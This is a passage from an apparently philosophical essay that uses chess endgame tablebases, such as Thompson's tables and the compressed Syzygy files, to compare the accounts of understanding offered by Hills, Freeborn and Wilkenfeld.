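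### What players learned from the tables

In 1977 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen-versus-rook ending against a table made by Ken Thompson, a computer scientist. Experts considered this ending a win for the queen. Browne started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, but he could not win within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending and tried again from a different position, and this time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

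The table for this ending has more than a million positions, so Browne could not have improved by memorising it. He must have found something much shorter that he could use at the board, though it was still well short of perfect. John Nunn, another grandmaster, searched endgame tables for instructive positions and wrote books about them. People can evidently learn from the tables, but they have to work out the explanations themselves.

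The tables also corrected a long-held belief among chess players that a lone knight could often hold a draw against two bishops. Thompson's 1983 table proved that the bishops generally win if we ignore the fifty-move limit. The table is always right but contains no reasons, whereas even the players who had misjudged this endgame could give reasons for many of their moves.

Some checkmates in the endgame tables take more than five hundred moves with perfect play. The chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked of a shorter win, a few hundred moves long, that a grandmaster would do no better in such endings than someone who had learned chess the day before. A player can look up each of the five hundred moves, confirm that it is best, and still see no plan in them.

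### How the accounts fare on chess

On Hills's account, looking up a win in the tables can give a person understanding if the win is short, but not if it is very long. In one position with king and queen against king, the winning move leaves the lone king with two possible replies, and the queen gives checkmate after either. Anyone who looks up these lines has an explanation of why the move wins. For a win in five hundred moves, the tables supply the same kind of explanation, a complete set of replies to every defence, but nobody can follow it or apply it to a similar position, so it does not give a person the abilities that Hills describes.

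The accounts based on compression have a different problem, because the Syzygy files are compressed. Recording a win, draw or loss for 424 trillion positions without compression would take about 84 terabytes. The files take 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position, and also contain information about how to win. So they satisfy Freeborn's inequality by a wide margin, but few people would say that a player with the files on her computer, or the computer itself, understands the endings.

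Wilkenfeld can answer that no person could remember or use such files. Freeborn can answer that the compression is the wrong kind, because it exploits repetitions in the data without modelling how the pieces work together. That may well be true, but Freeborn separates the right kind of compression from the wrong kind mainly by whether it still works on new data, and there are no new seven-piece positions to test it on.

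The rules of chess and the procedure for working backwards describe the tables much more briefly. They fit in a few pages of computer code and determine all 424 trillion answers. Together they are a rule in the sense used here, and someone who knows it can say exactly what makes a position a win. But she can't use it during a game, because the calculation would take far too long. Wilkenfeld's definition takes this into account, since it counts only the information that a person can actually generate. Freeborn's requires that the agent itself can work out the answers.

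To understand an ending, then, a player needs a description short enough to remember and quick enough to apply, such as "Confine the king to the edge with your queen, then bring up your own king." This description is less precise than the table, and following it often takes more moves to win, but it is far shorter than the table and far quicker to apply than the backward procedure.

Other learners find regularities in such tables without finding the full rule. Wang (2023) trained a neural network on a small random part of the endgame databases of Chinook, a program that plays checkers, and the network reached high accuracy. Haque (2021) compared Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on a neural network, with the perfect play in endgame tables, and examined which kinds of position were hard for it to learn. Such a network can play positions it has never met, but sometimes makes mistakes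 that a table would not. On Freeborn's account, it may understand more than the table even though it plays worse.

### Questions without an entry

The rules of chess have changed during the history of these tables. A player can claim a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and the tables revealed many wins that take longer. The chess authorities made exceptions for some endings, but later abolished them when even longer wins were found. A table that ignores the limit can count a position as a win when the players would draw.

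The limit also means that an instance must include a count of the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because whether a win comes in time depends on that count and two identical boards can differ in it. A table of the exact number of moves to checkmate under the limit therefore needs a separate entry for each possible count. Galen Huntington and Guy Haworth published such tables in 2015 for endings with up to five pieces. A programmer can make the change in a few lines of the backward procedure and run it again, but someone who has only the old entries cannot correct them.

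The difference is even clearer on a larger board. A table for the ordinary board has no entry for a king on the ninth row of a nine-by-nine board. A player who knows how to confine a king to the edge can try the same method there, and with king and queen against king she will probably win.

The player's success on the larger board is evidence about how she was already choosing her moves on the ordinary one, because she learned nothing new in between. A defender of the table will say, as with four-bit strings, that the larger board is a different concept. That is correct if the question is what she knows about the ordinary board.

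Asking why a position is a win does not change the instance set. Somebody could add a column of reasons, as with the parity table. But a student might then ask why the same idea fails when the king stands one square further away, or which of two reasons matters more. Each kind of question needs another column, and someone who understands the position must work out the answers before she can fill in the column.
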